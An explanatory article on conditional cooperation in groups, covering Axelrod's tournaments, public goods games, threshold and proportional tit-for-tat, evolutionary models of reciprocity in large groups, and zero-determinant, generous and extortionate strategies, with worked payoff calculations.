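# Conditional cooperation and tit-for-tat in groups, and what they imply for learning agents

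## What is a conditional cooperator, and what changes when there are more than two players?

Conditional cooperation means contributing to a common good only if others contribute too. A conditional cooperator in a shared flat does the washing-up as long as the flatmates do theirs, and stops when they stop. Economists, biologists and psychologists study this behaviour using games with fixed rules and numerical payoffs, so they can calculate exactly what a player gains by helping or by holding back. The players can be people in a laboratory or computer programs, either fixed or able to learn. The best-known results are for two players, but most common goods involve more, and in a larger group the condition is harder to state and much harder to enforce.

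### Two players

Most of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) used payoffs that are now standard: 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 point each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both players can reason this way, so both defect and get 1 point instead of 3. Other payoffs also work, as long as they keep the same order and mutual cooperation earns each player more than the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. Without the second condition, the players could escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other.

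Repeating the game gives each player a reason to care how the other will respond. But if the players know how many rounds there will be, reason carefully and care only about their own points, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. They may cooperate if they don't know which round will be the last. Axelrod writes w for the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's. The simplest reading of w is the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. One point in every round is then worth 1 + w + w² + ... = 1/(1 − w), or 10 points when w is 0.9.

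Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. With w at 0.9, two players who both use it cooperate throughout and collect 30 points each. A permanent defector who meets tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 14. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat gets about 26. The advantage of steady cooperation shrinks as later rounds count for less. Alternation does equally well when w drops to two thirds, and permanent defection does when w drops to one half.

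No strategy, including tit-for-tat, is best against every opponent. Against someone who always defects, for example, it is best to defect from the beginning. So Axelrod asked which strategies do well against a mixed field, and invited game theorists to submit programs to a round-robin tournament. Fourteen entries, plus a program that chose at random, played matches of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points per match, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have given. The top eight programs never defected first, or not until the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Axelrod then published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit-for-tat also won.

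Tit-for-tat could still end up in repeated defection. One entry, JOSS, played tit-for-tat except that it defected 10% of the time after the other player had cooperated. When JOSS met tit-for-tat, its first stray defection came on move 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting, each copying the other's previous move. A second stray defection on move 25 locked both into defection for the rest of the match. They finished with 241 and 236 points.

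Later work has weakened the reputation tit-for-tat gained from its two tournament victories. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament and argued that the strategy won because of the tournament's design, the measure of success and the particular payoffs. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament. Strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the population around them. Never being the first to defect paid off mainly in long matches or in matches without random errors.

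For groups, how tit-for-tat works matters more than how it ranks. With two players, its defection harms only the person who defected, and that person can see why.

### More than two players

Researchers mostly use two group games. In the public goods game, each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied and shared equally, however much or little each player put in. A player's payoff is

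endowment − own contribution + m × (total contributed by everyone)

where m, the marginal return, is what a player gets back from each unit that anyone contributes. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, describe the same pot with a multiplier r, and m is then r divided by n. The game is a dilemma when m is below 1, so that contributing costs the contributor something, and n times m is above 1, so that the group as a whole gains.

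In a standard case, four players have 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. Each token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, or 0.4 to each of the four players (1.6 in total) if it is contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth is a free-rider, who contributes nothing whatever the others do, the pot holds 60 tokens. The three contributors earn 24 each, and the free-rider earns 24 plus the 20 tokens it kept, for a total of 44. Whatever the other three contribute, a player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them, because it saves 20 and loses 8 from the pot.

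The other game is the multi-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. A player always scores more by defecting, but everyone scores more if all cooperate than if all defect. *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) builds it from the two-player game. Each player chooses one action, plays it against every other member of the group, and receives the sum of the two-player payoffs. With Axelrod's numbers and four players, each player gets 9 points if all cooperate and 3 if all defect. If two of the other three cooperate, a player gets 6 points by cooperating and 11 by defecting.

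Grujić and colleagues show that this game is a more general relative of the public goods game. The two differ in how much a player gains by defecting. In the pot game, the gain is always 12 tokens. In the pairwise version, with these payoffs, it grows with the number of other players who cooperate, from 3 points when none of the other three do to 6 points when all of them do.

### Why copying the last round stops being simple

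In the earlier example, the free-rider earns 44 tokens and the three contributors earn 24 each. If one contributor plays tit-for-tat and puts in nothing in the next round, the free-rider's earnings drop to 36 and those of the two remaining contributors drop to 16. All three lose 8 tokens, and the retaliating contributor has no way to direct more of the loss at the free-rider. The retaliation also doesn't work, since the free-rider still earns more than the 32 tokens it would earn if everyone contributed. Its earnings fall below that, to 28, only if a second contributor also withdraws, which leaves the last contributor with 8.

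In the pairwise version of the group game, a player performs the same action in all of its pairings at once, as Eriksson and Lindgren (2004) point out in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*. Axelrod's book instead assumes that a player may have many partners but meets them one at a time, recognises each and remembers their shared history, so it can cooperate with three of them and defect against the fourth. A group game is hard for a conditional cooperator mostly because it can't respond to each partner separately.

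If the multiplier r stays fixed, one player's withdrawal affects each of the others less as the group grows. With r at 1.6, going from four players to forty lowers m from 0.4 to 0.04, so a withdrawal reduces each other player's payoff by 0.8 tokens instead of 8. Hilbe and colleagues give this as one standard reason for doubting that reciprocity can work in large groups. Another is that members' past actions are harder to track.

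Even in a small group, players often cannot tell who contributed what, because they see only the total. If a contributor puts in 20 tokens and learns that the pot holds 50, the other three might have given 10 each, or one might have given 20, another 10 and the third nothing. Retaliation is also hard to recognize. The contributor who withdrew in the example above raised its own earnings from 24 to 36, and anyone who sees only the total cannot distinguish it from a second free-rider. Other conditional cooperators may then retaliate in turn, much as JOSS and tit-for-tat did, but in a group there may be no one who knows who defected first.

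Tit-for-tat is also harder to define with more than two players. In a two-player game, a player can copy the other's last move. But if two of three others cooperated and one defected, there is no single move to copy, so the strategy has to specify how to respond to a mixed result. Researchers have proposed several rules for this.

Threshold tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, and afterwards only if at least k of the other players cooperated in the previous round. Eriksson and Lindgren treat this as a family of strategies, running from k = 0 (cooperate regardless) to k = n (never cooperate, since a player has only n − 1 others to count). The choice of k strongly affects whether cooperation lasts. Proportional tit-for-tat instead cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated. With two players, both the proportional rule and the threshold rule with k =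 1 reduce to ordinary tit-for-tat. Hilbe and colleagues consider the proportional rule the more natural extension to groups.

The moody conditional cooperator, which comes from experiments with people, also responds to its own last move. In the formula of Grujić and colleagues, a player who cooperated last time cooperates again with probability (1 − x)p₀ + xp₁, where x is the share of the others who cooperated and p₁ is larger than p₀. A player who defected last time cooperates with a fixed probability q, however many of the others cooperated. For illustration, they use p₀ = 0.40, p₁ = 0.80 and q = 0.20, chosen to represent two experiments.

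| Version | What it responds to | After two of three others cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold tit-for-tat | Whether at least k of the others cooperated | Cooperates if k is 1 or 2; defects if k is 3 |
| Proportional tit-for-tat | The share of the others who cooperated | Cooperates with probability 0.67 |
| Moody conditional cooperator | That share, and its own last action | Cooperates with probability 0.67 if it cooperated itself, 0.20 if it defected |

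So the same event, one defection among three others, can lead to certain cooperation, certain defection or a random choice between them. A proportional player and a moody one behave identically here until the moody player has defected once. After that, the moody player returns to cooperation only at the fixed rate q, however much the others cooperate, whereas tit-for-tat always returns as soon as the other player does.

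All these rules use two actions, but players who can contribute any amount can also follow a graded rule. Takezawa's *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'* models players who continuously adjust their contribution to the average contribution of the other members. If the others make partial contributions, such a player does too, without having to choose at random between contributing and not contributing.

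### What the cooperation is conditional on

Every rule in the table reacts to past behaviour, which suits a purely selfish player, the kind Axelrod assumes. Tit-for-tat gets such a player more points because the other player may respond in later rounds, so a selfish player has no use for it in a game that will not be repeated.

Experimental economists generally use the term for people whose contributions rise and fall with their beliefs about the group's average contribution, as in Chaudhuri's (2010) survey, *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*. This definition depends on expected rather than past behaviour, so it can apply in the first round, before anyone has a record to react to. In a repeated game, reactions and expectations are difficult to separate, since people form expectations largely from what they have just seen. A player who contributes less after a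 bad round may be retaliating, or may simply expect another bad round.

*Moral reasoning and moral competence as predictors of cooperative behavior* reports a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody met the same partner twice or knew how a new partner had treated others. Players therefore could not retaliate directly, as tit-for-tat requires. Yet people who had cooperated with a defector were much less likely to cooperate again, even though their new partners had done them no harm. They may have concluded that the whole pool was less cooperative than they had hoped, or they may just have been fed up. The experiment does not show which.

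Expectations alone do not explain contributions, though. In the four-player pot, a player earns 12 more by keeping the 20 tokens than by contributing them, whatever the others do. In a single round, a selfish player therefore has the same reason to free-ride whether they are certain the other three will contribute everything or certain they will contribute nothing. If people still contribute more when they expect others to contribute more, they must have some other motive. In a repeated game, they could be acting strategically to keep a profitable arrangement going. In a game played once, the motive has to be something like a preference. The player would rather take 32 alongside three other contributors than 44 at their expense, but does not want to be the only contributor and end up with 8.

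Economists try to isolate that preference with the strategy method, in which people state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Their answers therefore don't depend on guesses about what the others will contribute, and if the game is played only once, there is no later round to influence. Someone whose stated contributions still rise with the others' average is not seeking strategic gain, unless they have misunderstood the game.

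## When does tit-for-tat hold up in a larger group?

Whether threshold tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation depends on k, the number of other players who must have cooperated before it will cooperate. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, and Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*, worked out what happens to the strategy at each value of k when free-riders are present. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, later revisited these strategies.

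In these evolutionary models, players in a large population have fixed strategies and play repeatedly in groups of n. Strategies that earn more become more common. In each round, a cooperator gives up c and produces b, which the whole group shares equally, so everyone, including the cooperator, receives b/n. This is the public goods game with all-or-nothing contributions. When c is 1, the marginal return m is b/n.

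Unless otherwise noted, the numerical examples use b = 2, c = 1 and a continuation probability w of 0.9 (ten rounds on average). They are original calculations from the payoffs, not figures from the papers.

### What a lone free-rider can get away with

In a group of one free-rider and n − 1 threshold players, each threshold player sees n − 2 others cooperating. If k is n − 2 or lower, the threshold players keep cooperating for the whole game. The free-rider then earns b(n − 1)/n per round, whereas it would earn b − c by cooperating. It therefore gains c − b/n per round by free-riding, which is positive in any dilemma, and a longer game only increases its total gain. With four players, the free-rider gets 1.5 points a round instead of 1.

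The strictest version sets k at n − 1, so it cooperates only if everyone else did. Now the free-rider collects b(n − 1)/n once. All the others stop, and it gets nothing from then on. A player in a group made up entirely of strict players earns b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. The strict version therefore resists a lone free-rider if

b − c > (1 − w)b(n − 1)/n.

This condition is easy to meet. In the example, the left side is 1, and the right side is 0.15 with four players and 0.19 with 32. Even in an enormous group, any w above one half is enough. So group size hardly threatens the strict version once everybody uses it, but reaching that point is difficult.

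### Living with free-riders

A softer version can survive alongside free-riders, though it can't keep them out. Suppose one player uses threshold tit-for-tat instead of free-riding. If fewer than k of the others use it, the player's first-round contribution doesn't sustain cooperation. If more than k do, the group would keep cooperating without this player, who gives up c − b/n in every round for no added benefit. The strategy does better than free-riding only when exactly k of the others use it, because the group then needs this player to keep cooperating. Even then, each of the k + 1 cooperators has to get back more than they contribute, which requires (k + 1)b/n to be greater than c.

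In a four-player group with k = 2, a threshold player grouped with two other threshold players and a free-rider earns 0.5 points a round, or 5 in total. If that player free-rides instead, the other two stop cooperating after the first round and the player earns only 1. Averaged over all the groups that can form at random, threshold players do better than free-riders when they make up between 23% and 69% of the population. Below 23%, they die out. Above 69%, a free-rider usually lands in a group that keeps cooperating anyway, so the share of threshold players falls. The population can settle at 69% threshold players, with about 64% of groups still cooperating after the first round.

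Coexistence is harder with eight players. If k is 6, threshold players can grow from 61% and settle at 83%. If k is 4 or 5, no mixture allows coexistence, because a player gains too little when its cooperation is decisive compared with what it loses by cooperating when that makes no difference. If k is 3 or below, cooperators at best break even when there are only just enough of them. If games last 100 rounds on average instead of ten, coexistence also becomes possible at k = 5.

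Boyd and colleagues conclude that, in general, strategies that tolerate more defectors end up with fewer cooperators. They compare the result to public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pays for while most listen free. The comparison illustrates the equilibrium but does not test the model, since donors may have motives unrelated to what other listeners gave.

Joshi raised a more hopeful possibility, in which a lenient version becomes established among free-riders, a stricter one then replaces it, and so on until the free-riders are gone. Whether this happens depends on the payoffs, and it does not happen in the four-player example. Suppose a strict player enters the population that has settled at 69% and joins a group with two k = 2 players and a free-rider. It stops cooperating after one round, benefits from the k = 2 players' cooperation for one more, and earns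 1.4 points in total. A k = 2 player in its place would have earned 5. In all other groups the two types earn the same, so the strict player earns less on average.

### How common the strict version has to be

A single strict player among free-riders loses c by contributing, gets b/n back and then stops contributing, so it always earns less than they do. Strict players can spread only if enough of them are in the same group. Let p be their share of the population, and let groups form at random.

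In the first round, a strict player receives the same benefit from the others as a free-rider in its place would. It also pays c and gets b/n back, so it falls behind by c − b/n. From the second round on, a group containing even one free-rider produces nothing, and both types earn zero. The strict player gains only if all n − 1 of the others are strict as well, which happens with probability p^(n−1). It then earns b − c in every later round. A gain of b − c in every round after the first is worth w(b − c)/(1 − w), so strict players do better than free-riders when

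p^(n−1) × w(b − c)/(1 − w) > c − b/n,

or, rearranged,

p^(n−1) > (c − b/n)(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

With b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the right-hand side is (1 − 2/n)/9. For four players that is 0.056, and its cube root is 0.38, so strict players need to make up more than 38% of the population.

| Players (n) | Share needed with b fixed at 2 | Marginal return in that case | Share needed with marginal return fixed at 0.5 | Total benefit b in that case |
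|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 0.5 | 38% | 2 |
| 8 | 70% | 0.25 | 57% | 4 |
| 16 | 86% | 0.125 | 72% | 8 |
| 32 | 93% | 0.0625 | 83% | 16 |

With b fixed, a larger group divides the same benefit from each contribution among more people, as it would a harvest. With m fixed, each person gets as much from a contribution as they would in a smaller group, as ships do from a lighthouse, so a contribution to a group of 32 produces eight times as much in total as one to a group of four. Even with this large advantage for bigger groups, the required share still rises to 83%. Many real goods probably lie between these cases or do even worse in very large groups, where each extra contribution adds less.

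Making the game longer lowers the required share only a little. If w is 0.99, so that groups play 100 rounds on average, the required share in a group of 32 falls from 93% to 86% with b fixed at 2. Ten times as many rounds make the gain from sustained cooperation about ten times as large, but the chance that a group has no free-riders drops so steeply as p falls that a small decrease in p offsets the larger gain.

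Henrich and Boyd (2001) sum up Boyd and Richerson's result as a rule of thumb that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related. With b fixed at 2, the required share is about 76% at ten, but it rises smoothly with group size and has no threshold there. Whether ten is a useful limit depends on how long the groups last and how the benefit changes with their size.

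### What a player would have to believe

The same inequality applies to a player who reasons about how to start. Here p is the player's estimate of the chance that any given other player will use the strict strategy.

In a group of 32 with b fixed at 2, a player who starts by cooperating gives up 0.94 points in the first round. If everyone else turns out to be strict, the player gets 1 point in every later round, worth 9 points in total. Starting with cooperation is therefore worthwhile if there is a little over a 10% chance that all 31 others are strict. If the others decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to be strict for the chance to be that high. If each is 90% likely to be strict, the chance that all of them are is below 4%, and the player loses points on average by cooperating first.

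In a large group, a player that cares only about its own points should start with strict tit-for-tat only if it expects nearly every other player to do the same. In a group of four, it can do so while being much less sure of each of the others. This reasoning doesn't describe what people in experiments expect or how they respond.

The original model assumes that each member's strategy is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that either everybody in a group is strict or everybody free-rides, perhaps because they all learned the same rule. Then a player who isn't sure which kind of group it is in needs only the 10% chance that the group is strict. With b fixed at 2, this figure never goes above 11%, even for a group of thousands. In the original model, cooperation is so hard to sustain in large groups mainly because each extra member adds another independent chance that it fails.

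### When members of a group resemble each other

Boyd and colleagues drop the assumption that groups form at random. In their model, groups exchange a limited number of migrants in each generation, so members tend to share ancestors and therefore strategies. They measure this resemblance by relatedness, R, which is 0 for randomly chosen members, one eighth for first cousins and one quarter for half-siblings. Earlier models by Boyd and his co-authors also included relatedness and found that it soon stopped helping as groups grew. But those models drew group members one by one, with constant relatedness. Boyd and colleagues point out that if two members share a gene from a common ancestor, others in the group are more likely to share it too, so groups with many cooperators occur more often.

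They define a threshold θ as the fraction of the group that must have cooperated. The relatedness that rare cooperators need in order to spread is roughly

R ≈ −ln(1 − θ) / (ln[(T − 1)v_θ / (−v₀)] − ln(1 − θ)).

Here T is the number of rounds, v_θ is a cooperator's net gain per round when just enough members cooperate, and −v₀ is its loss when almost nobody else does. If the gain and the loss are both 1 and the game lasts 100 rounds, the formula gives a relatedness of about 5% for a threshold of 20%, 10% for 40%, 26% for 80%, and 39% for 95%. Boyd and colleagues derived the formula for large groups and long games and found that it gives an upper bound on the relatedness needed. Their numerical checks suggest it is also useful for groups of modest size.

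This solves half of the problem. Tolerant strategies can get started among distant relatives, but they settle into a mixture in which many or most members contribute nothing. Strict strategies could support cooperation by everyone, but they can get started only among close relatives. Boyd and colleagues conclude that something else must explain very widespread cooperation. They cite the Turkana, who have no formal coercive institutions but whose men virtually all take part in warfare. They argue that the explanation is punishment by group members who punish only if enough others are willing to. Their formula shows that this family of reciprocal strategies would have difficulty producing the same outcome, but it does not show that punishment is responsible.

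*Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (2014) models a more realistic population structure, with small social groups inside larger ethnolinguistic ones. Its results also indicate that earlier work was too pessimistic about cooperation. But cooperation still evolves only if social groups are small and relatedness within the ethnolinguistic group is at the high end of researchers' estimates, so the revision to the original result seems fairly modest.

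### When contributions can vary

In Joshi's model and in Boyd and Richerson's, players either cooperate fully or defect fully, so one missing contribution ends all cooperation under a strict threshold but changes nothing under a softer one. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, let contributions vary continuously and found that this greatly widened the basin of attraction, the range of starting shares from which reciprocators could take over. The basin also grew with the marginal return. In a talk on the model, Takezawa reported that reciprocity became more likely to evolve even in randomly formed groups of more than 100.

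A simplified calculation for large groups, which is not Takezawa and Price's own, suggests why. Suppose reciprocators contribute one unit in the first round and afterwards match the average contribution of the others. In a group of 1,001, an extra unit from one player raises the average that each of the others sees by only a thousandth of a unit. If a share p of those others are reciprocators, however, there are 1,000 × p of them to respond, and together they put in p extra units in the next round. These bring in another p² units in the round after that, and so on. Weighted by the chance that each round takes place, the total response is

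wp + (wp)² + ... = wp/(1 − wp).

The player gets back m of every unit. Contributing the extra unit cost 1 − m to begin with, so it pays if m × wp/(1 − wp) is greater than 1 − m. This simplifies to

p > (1 − m)/w.

In large groups, the share that reciprocators need doesn't depend on group size, because each reciprocator responds less in a bigger group but there are more of them. With m = 0.5 and w = 0.9, that share is about 56%. With the same payoffs, the strict threshold strategy needs 83% in a group of 32 and 93% in a group of 100.

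This advantage depends heavily on the marginal return, and when the return is low, a graded response makes reciprocity easier to exploit. With b fixed at 2, m is only 0.0625 in a group of 32, and the condition would require a share above 100%. Retaliation is then too gentle, because a lone free-rider reduces the other players' contributions by only about 3% a round. The free-rider collects about 15 points over the game, compared with 10 for members of a fully cooperative group. The strict strategy would have resisted this free-rider, which would have earned less than 2 points before everyone stopped contributing.

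Players who adjust only part of the way are even easier to exploit. *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* models a player who starts with some contribution and then, each round, closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its own contribution and the others' average. A free-rider facing three such players, who start by contributing fully, earns 3.75 points if they close the whole gap each round and 6 if they close half. It would earn 10 by cooperating, so in this small group the slower response still makes free-riding worse than cooperating, but by a smaller margin.

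In Takezawa and Price's model, reciprocators could realistically invade a population of free-riders only when the marginal return was close to its maximum. This is consistent with the simplified formula, in which the required share approaches zero only as m approaches 1, where members lose almost nothing by contributing. Letting members of a group resemble each other helped continuous reciprocators much more than all-or-nothing ones. Even so, Takezawa and Price concluded that continuous reciprocity evolves more easily in large groups only under unusual circumstances, a much less optimistic view than the talk's.

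Such a model may also leave out strategies that undermine cooperation. *Super-Additive Cooperation*, a working paper on repeated interaction and competition between groups, reports that repetition does not reliably support cooperation when actions vary continuously, because of "ambiguous reciprocity", a type of strategy that models of reciprocal altruism generally exclude. A strategy with a wide basin of attraction against free-riders may therefore still fail against other strategies. Repetition did support cooperation when combined with competition between groups.

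### When luck plays a part

All the threshold shares so far assume a population so large that luck averages out, so a strategy below its threshold always shrinks. Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, object that the case against reciprocity in large groups depends on this assumption. In a finite population, a few reciprocators can pass the threshold by luck alone.

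It is possible to work out how much this helps the strict strategy. The usual benchmark is a newcomer whose strategy has no effect on payoffs. In a population of N, it eventually takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours a single strict newcomer among free-riders if its chance is better than this. When payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and the population is reasonably large, the condition is that the newcomer's advantage, averaged over every share p from 0 to 1 with weight 1 − p, must be positive. The weights matter because the newcomer has to get through the low shares, where it is at a disadvantage, before it can reach the high ones. For the strict strategy the condition becomes

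(c − b/n)(1 − w) / (w(b − c)) < 2 / (n(n + 1)).

The left side is again the chance of a fully strict group at which the strategy breaks even. With b fixed at 2 and four players, the left side is 0.056 and the right side is 0.1, so selection favours the newcomer. With eight players, the left side is 0.083 and the right side is 0.028, so selection does not favour it. With m fixed at 0.5, selection favours the newcomer in a group of eight but narrowly fails to in a group of 16. If the average game lasts 20 rounds instead of ten, selection favours the newcomer even with 32 players.

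Kurokawa and Ihara's objection therefore matters, because a required share of 80% or more does not by itself rule out reciprocity emerging. But a strategy can be favoured in this sense and still usually disappear. In a population of 100, the benchmark newcomer takes over once in 100 attempts, and a strict newcomer only has to do better than that to count as favoured. The calculation is also of little use to an individual deciding how to play in one group, where the 93% still applies.

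Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, also used a finite population, of 100 players, but did not restrict them to threshold strategies. They included every strategy that starts with a fixed action and then responds to the number of cooperators in the previous round, which gives 128 strategies for a group of five and 4,096 for a group of ten. The most successful was not a threshold strategy, and it owed much of its success to recovering quickly from errors. But when they matched it against free-riders alone, in groups of five playing 25 rounds on average, it too had to reach a critical share of the population before selection favoured it, so players still faced a coordination problem. A larger multiplier on the pot lowered the critical share.

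In other models the population may never settle. Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues (2012) studied players who decide whether to cooperate based on what they consider a fair outcome for the group. Reciprocity towards groups allowed cooperation to emerge, and the populations showed critical shares, lasting mixtures of strategies, and cycles. A share that looks safe may therefore not remain safe once strategies with other thresholds appear.

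*Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) restricts players' strategies the least. It allows arbitrary strategies in repeated public goods games, including ones that depend on more than the previous round. Even then, larger groups hinder cooperation and longer memories help it, as the title indicates.

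## Which group strategies survive mistakes and resist exploitation?

The threshold calculations assumed that players always do what they intend. Suppose instead that in every round each player has a small probability e of doing the opposite. In a group where everyone uses proportional tit-for-tat, let x be the expected share of players who cooperate. Averaged over the group, the share of others whom a player sees cooperating is also x, so a share x of the players intend to cooperate in the next round. Of these, 1 − e succeed, and a fraction e of the remaining players cooperate by mistake:

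x' = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x) = (1 − 2e)x + e.

Players who copy what they saw have no tendency to return to cooperation after a mistake, so mistakes accumulate and the cooperation rate drifts toward one half. If each move has a probability e of being flipped by mistake, the rate's distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e every round. With e at 0.01, a group that starts with full cooperation falls to 75% in about 34 rounds, whatever its size.

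A single mistake can permanently reduce cooperation. If one of four players defects by mistake and nobody errs again, expected cooperation stays at 75%. The players keep choosing at random until they all happen to make the same choice, ending in full cooperation three times in four and full defection otherwise. Players using threshold rules either stop cooperating after the first missing contribution or tolerate a free-rider as well as a mistake. A better rule would let the group recover from mistakes without rewarding free-riding.

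As before, numerical examples without a named source are original calculations with b = 2, c = 1 and, for games that end, w = 0.9.

### Forcing a relation between payoffs

One advantage of proportional tit-for-tat is that, over a long game without mistakes, it earns the average payoff of the other players, whatever strategies they use. In the public goods game everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so payoffs differ only because some players pay c more often than others. A proportional player cooperates as often as the others do on average, so it also pays c as often as they do on average.

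In their work on alliances, Hilbe and colleagues show that this is one case of a larger family. Press and Dyson had discovered in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, and they also exist in groups. The player chooses its probability of cooperating from its own last action and the number of others who cooperated, in such a way that in the long run

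others' average payoff = σ × own payoff + (1 − σ) × L.

Here σ is the payoff slope and L is the baseline payoff, which everyone earns if all players use the same strategy of this kind. The player can choose σ and L only within limits, because its cooperation probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The others cannot break the relation, even by coordinating against the player. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, the relation holds approximately. For proportional tit-for-tat, the expected gap over the whole game is at most c, the cost of one contribution.

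Proportional tit-for-tat is the fair case, with σ = 1, but it is fair only relative to the other players' average payoff. In a group of two proportional players, a permanent free-rider and an unconditional cooperator, the proportional players end up cooperating half the time and earn 0.5 points a round. The free-rider earns 1 and the unconditional cooperator earns 0, so each proportional player matches the average of the others but earns half as much as the free-rider.

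An extortionate player sets L at the payoff from full defection, which is zero here, and σ between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.8, the others earn on average 80% of what the extortioner earns. Because their average payoff and the extortioner's rise together, the others do best as a group by cooperating fully, even though this benefits the extortioner more.

A generous player sets L at the payoff from full cooperation, b − c, again with σ between 0 and 1. If cooperation is incomplete, the generous player loses more than the others do on average. For example, if σ = 0.8 and full cooperation would earn each player 1 point a round, the others average 0.6 when the generous player earns 0.5.

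The three rules look quite similar in play. Hilbe and colleagues derive versions with σ = 0.8 for a group of four. After a round in which a player and two of the three others cooperated, a generous player cooperates again with probability 0.77, a proportional player with probability 0.67 and an extortionate player with probability 0.57. After full defection, the generous player cooperates with probability 0.20 and the other two never do. After full cooperation, the extortionate player cooperates with probability only 0.80.

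These small differences have large effects once players make mistakes. If a share x of a group of generous players cooperated in the last round, the share who intend to cooperate next is 0.2 + 0.8x, so on average the shortfall from full cooperation shrinks by a fifth each round. With 1% mistakes, cooperation settles at about 95%, compared with 50% for proportional tit-for-tat. In a group of extortioners, the share who intend to cooperate next is 0.8x, so cooperation shrinks by a fifth each round even without mistakes. With 1% mistakes, it settles at about 5%.

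### One player's power and what an alliance adds

A single player can be fair in a group of any size, but its power to do anything more extreme shrinks as the group grows, because its contribution makes less difference to each of the others. Hilbe and colleagues calculate the most that a single extortioner can earn as a multiple of the others' average. With b = 2, the limit is 3 in a group of four, 2.3 in a group of eight and close to 2 in a very large group. A permanent free-rider earns the same multiple, so even the most extreme conditional extortion gives a player no greater relative lead than contributing nothing.

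With two players, a zero-determinant player can also fix the other's payoff at a chosen level. In the public goods game with c = 1, a single player can fix the others' average payoff only if n is at most 2b/(b − 1), which is four when b = 2. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends Press and Dyson's method directly and similarly finds that a single zero-determinant player is weaker when there are more participants or a larger multiplier on the pot.

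Players can regain some of this power by agreeing in advance to use the same rule. If k of them do, the relation holds between the average payoff of the allies and that of the outsiders, with a slope of

(σ(n − 1) − (k − 1)) / (n − k).

In a group of 20, one extortioner with σ = 0.8 leaves the others with an average of 80% of its own payoff. An alliance of eight such extortioners leaves the other 12 players with 68% of the allies' average. With b = 2, an alliance of at least half the group can extort without limit, and seven players out of 20 are enough to fix the average payoff of the other 13. A larger fair alliance gains no such power, because its slope is always 1.

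Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances in groups of seven whose other members used random rules that depended only on the last round. Extortionate alliances had the largest lead over the outsiders, and fair ones produced the least inequality. Generous alliances earned the highest payoffs, provided they were large enough. When fair or extortionate allies retaliate against an outsider, they also hurt each other. Once a generous alliance reaches a critical size, an outsider does best by being generous too. The model assumes the alliance already exists, so it doesn't show how self-interested players would form one or keep it together.

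### Generosity in small groups and selfishness in large ones

A strategy that can enforce a relation between payoffs won't necessarily spread. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, simulated a population of 100 players who formed random groups, tended to imitate those who earned more, and occasionally tried another strategy at random. Each player could be a free-rider, an extortioner, a proportional player, a generous player or an unconditional cooperator. The multiplier on the pot was 2, and the extortionate and generous strategies both had a slope of 0.8.

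The population started with only free-riders. In groups of four, generous players could not get established if free-riding was the only alternative, because a lone generous player loses points to the free-riders around it. Extortioners and proportional players don't cooperate after a round in which everyone defects, so in the long run they earn the same as free-riders and can become common by chance. Once they were common, generous players could take over. But unconditional cooperators do as well as generous players while everyone is cooperating, so they could also spread by chance, which allowed free-riders to return. With all five strategies available, the population cycled between cooperation and defection.

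In groups of eight, the population ended up with free-riders or extortioners. Across the group sizes they simulated, generous players were the most common type only when groups had fewer than six members. The limit of six also follows from the payoffs. A free-rider earns more than a group of generous players would earn without it if

n > (2 − σ)/(1 − σ),

which is 6 when σ = 0.8. A lone free-rider among generous players earns 0.69 points a round in a group of four, 1.00 in a group of six and 1.20 in a group of eight. It would earn 1 by cooperating.

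Players can make the rule less generous in larger groups, but then it repairs mistakes more slowly. In a group of 32, the rule resists a lone free-rider only if σ is at least 0.968. At that value, the group makes up only about 3% of any shortfall per round. With a 1% mistake rate, cooperation settles at about 81%, compared with 97% under the most generous rule that resists a free-rider in a group of four.

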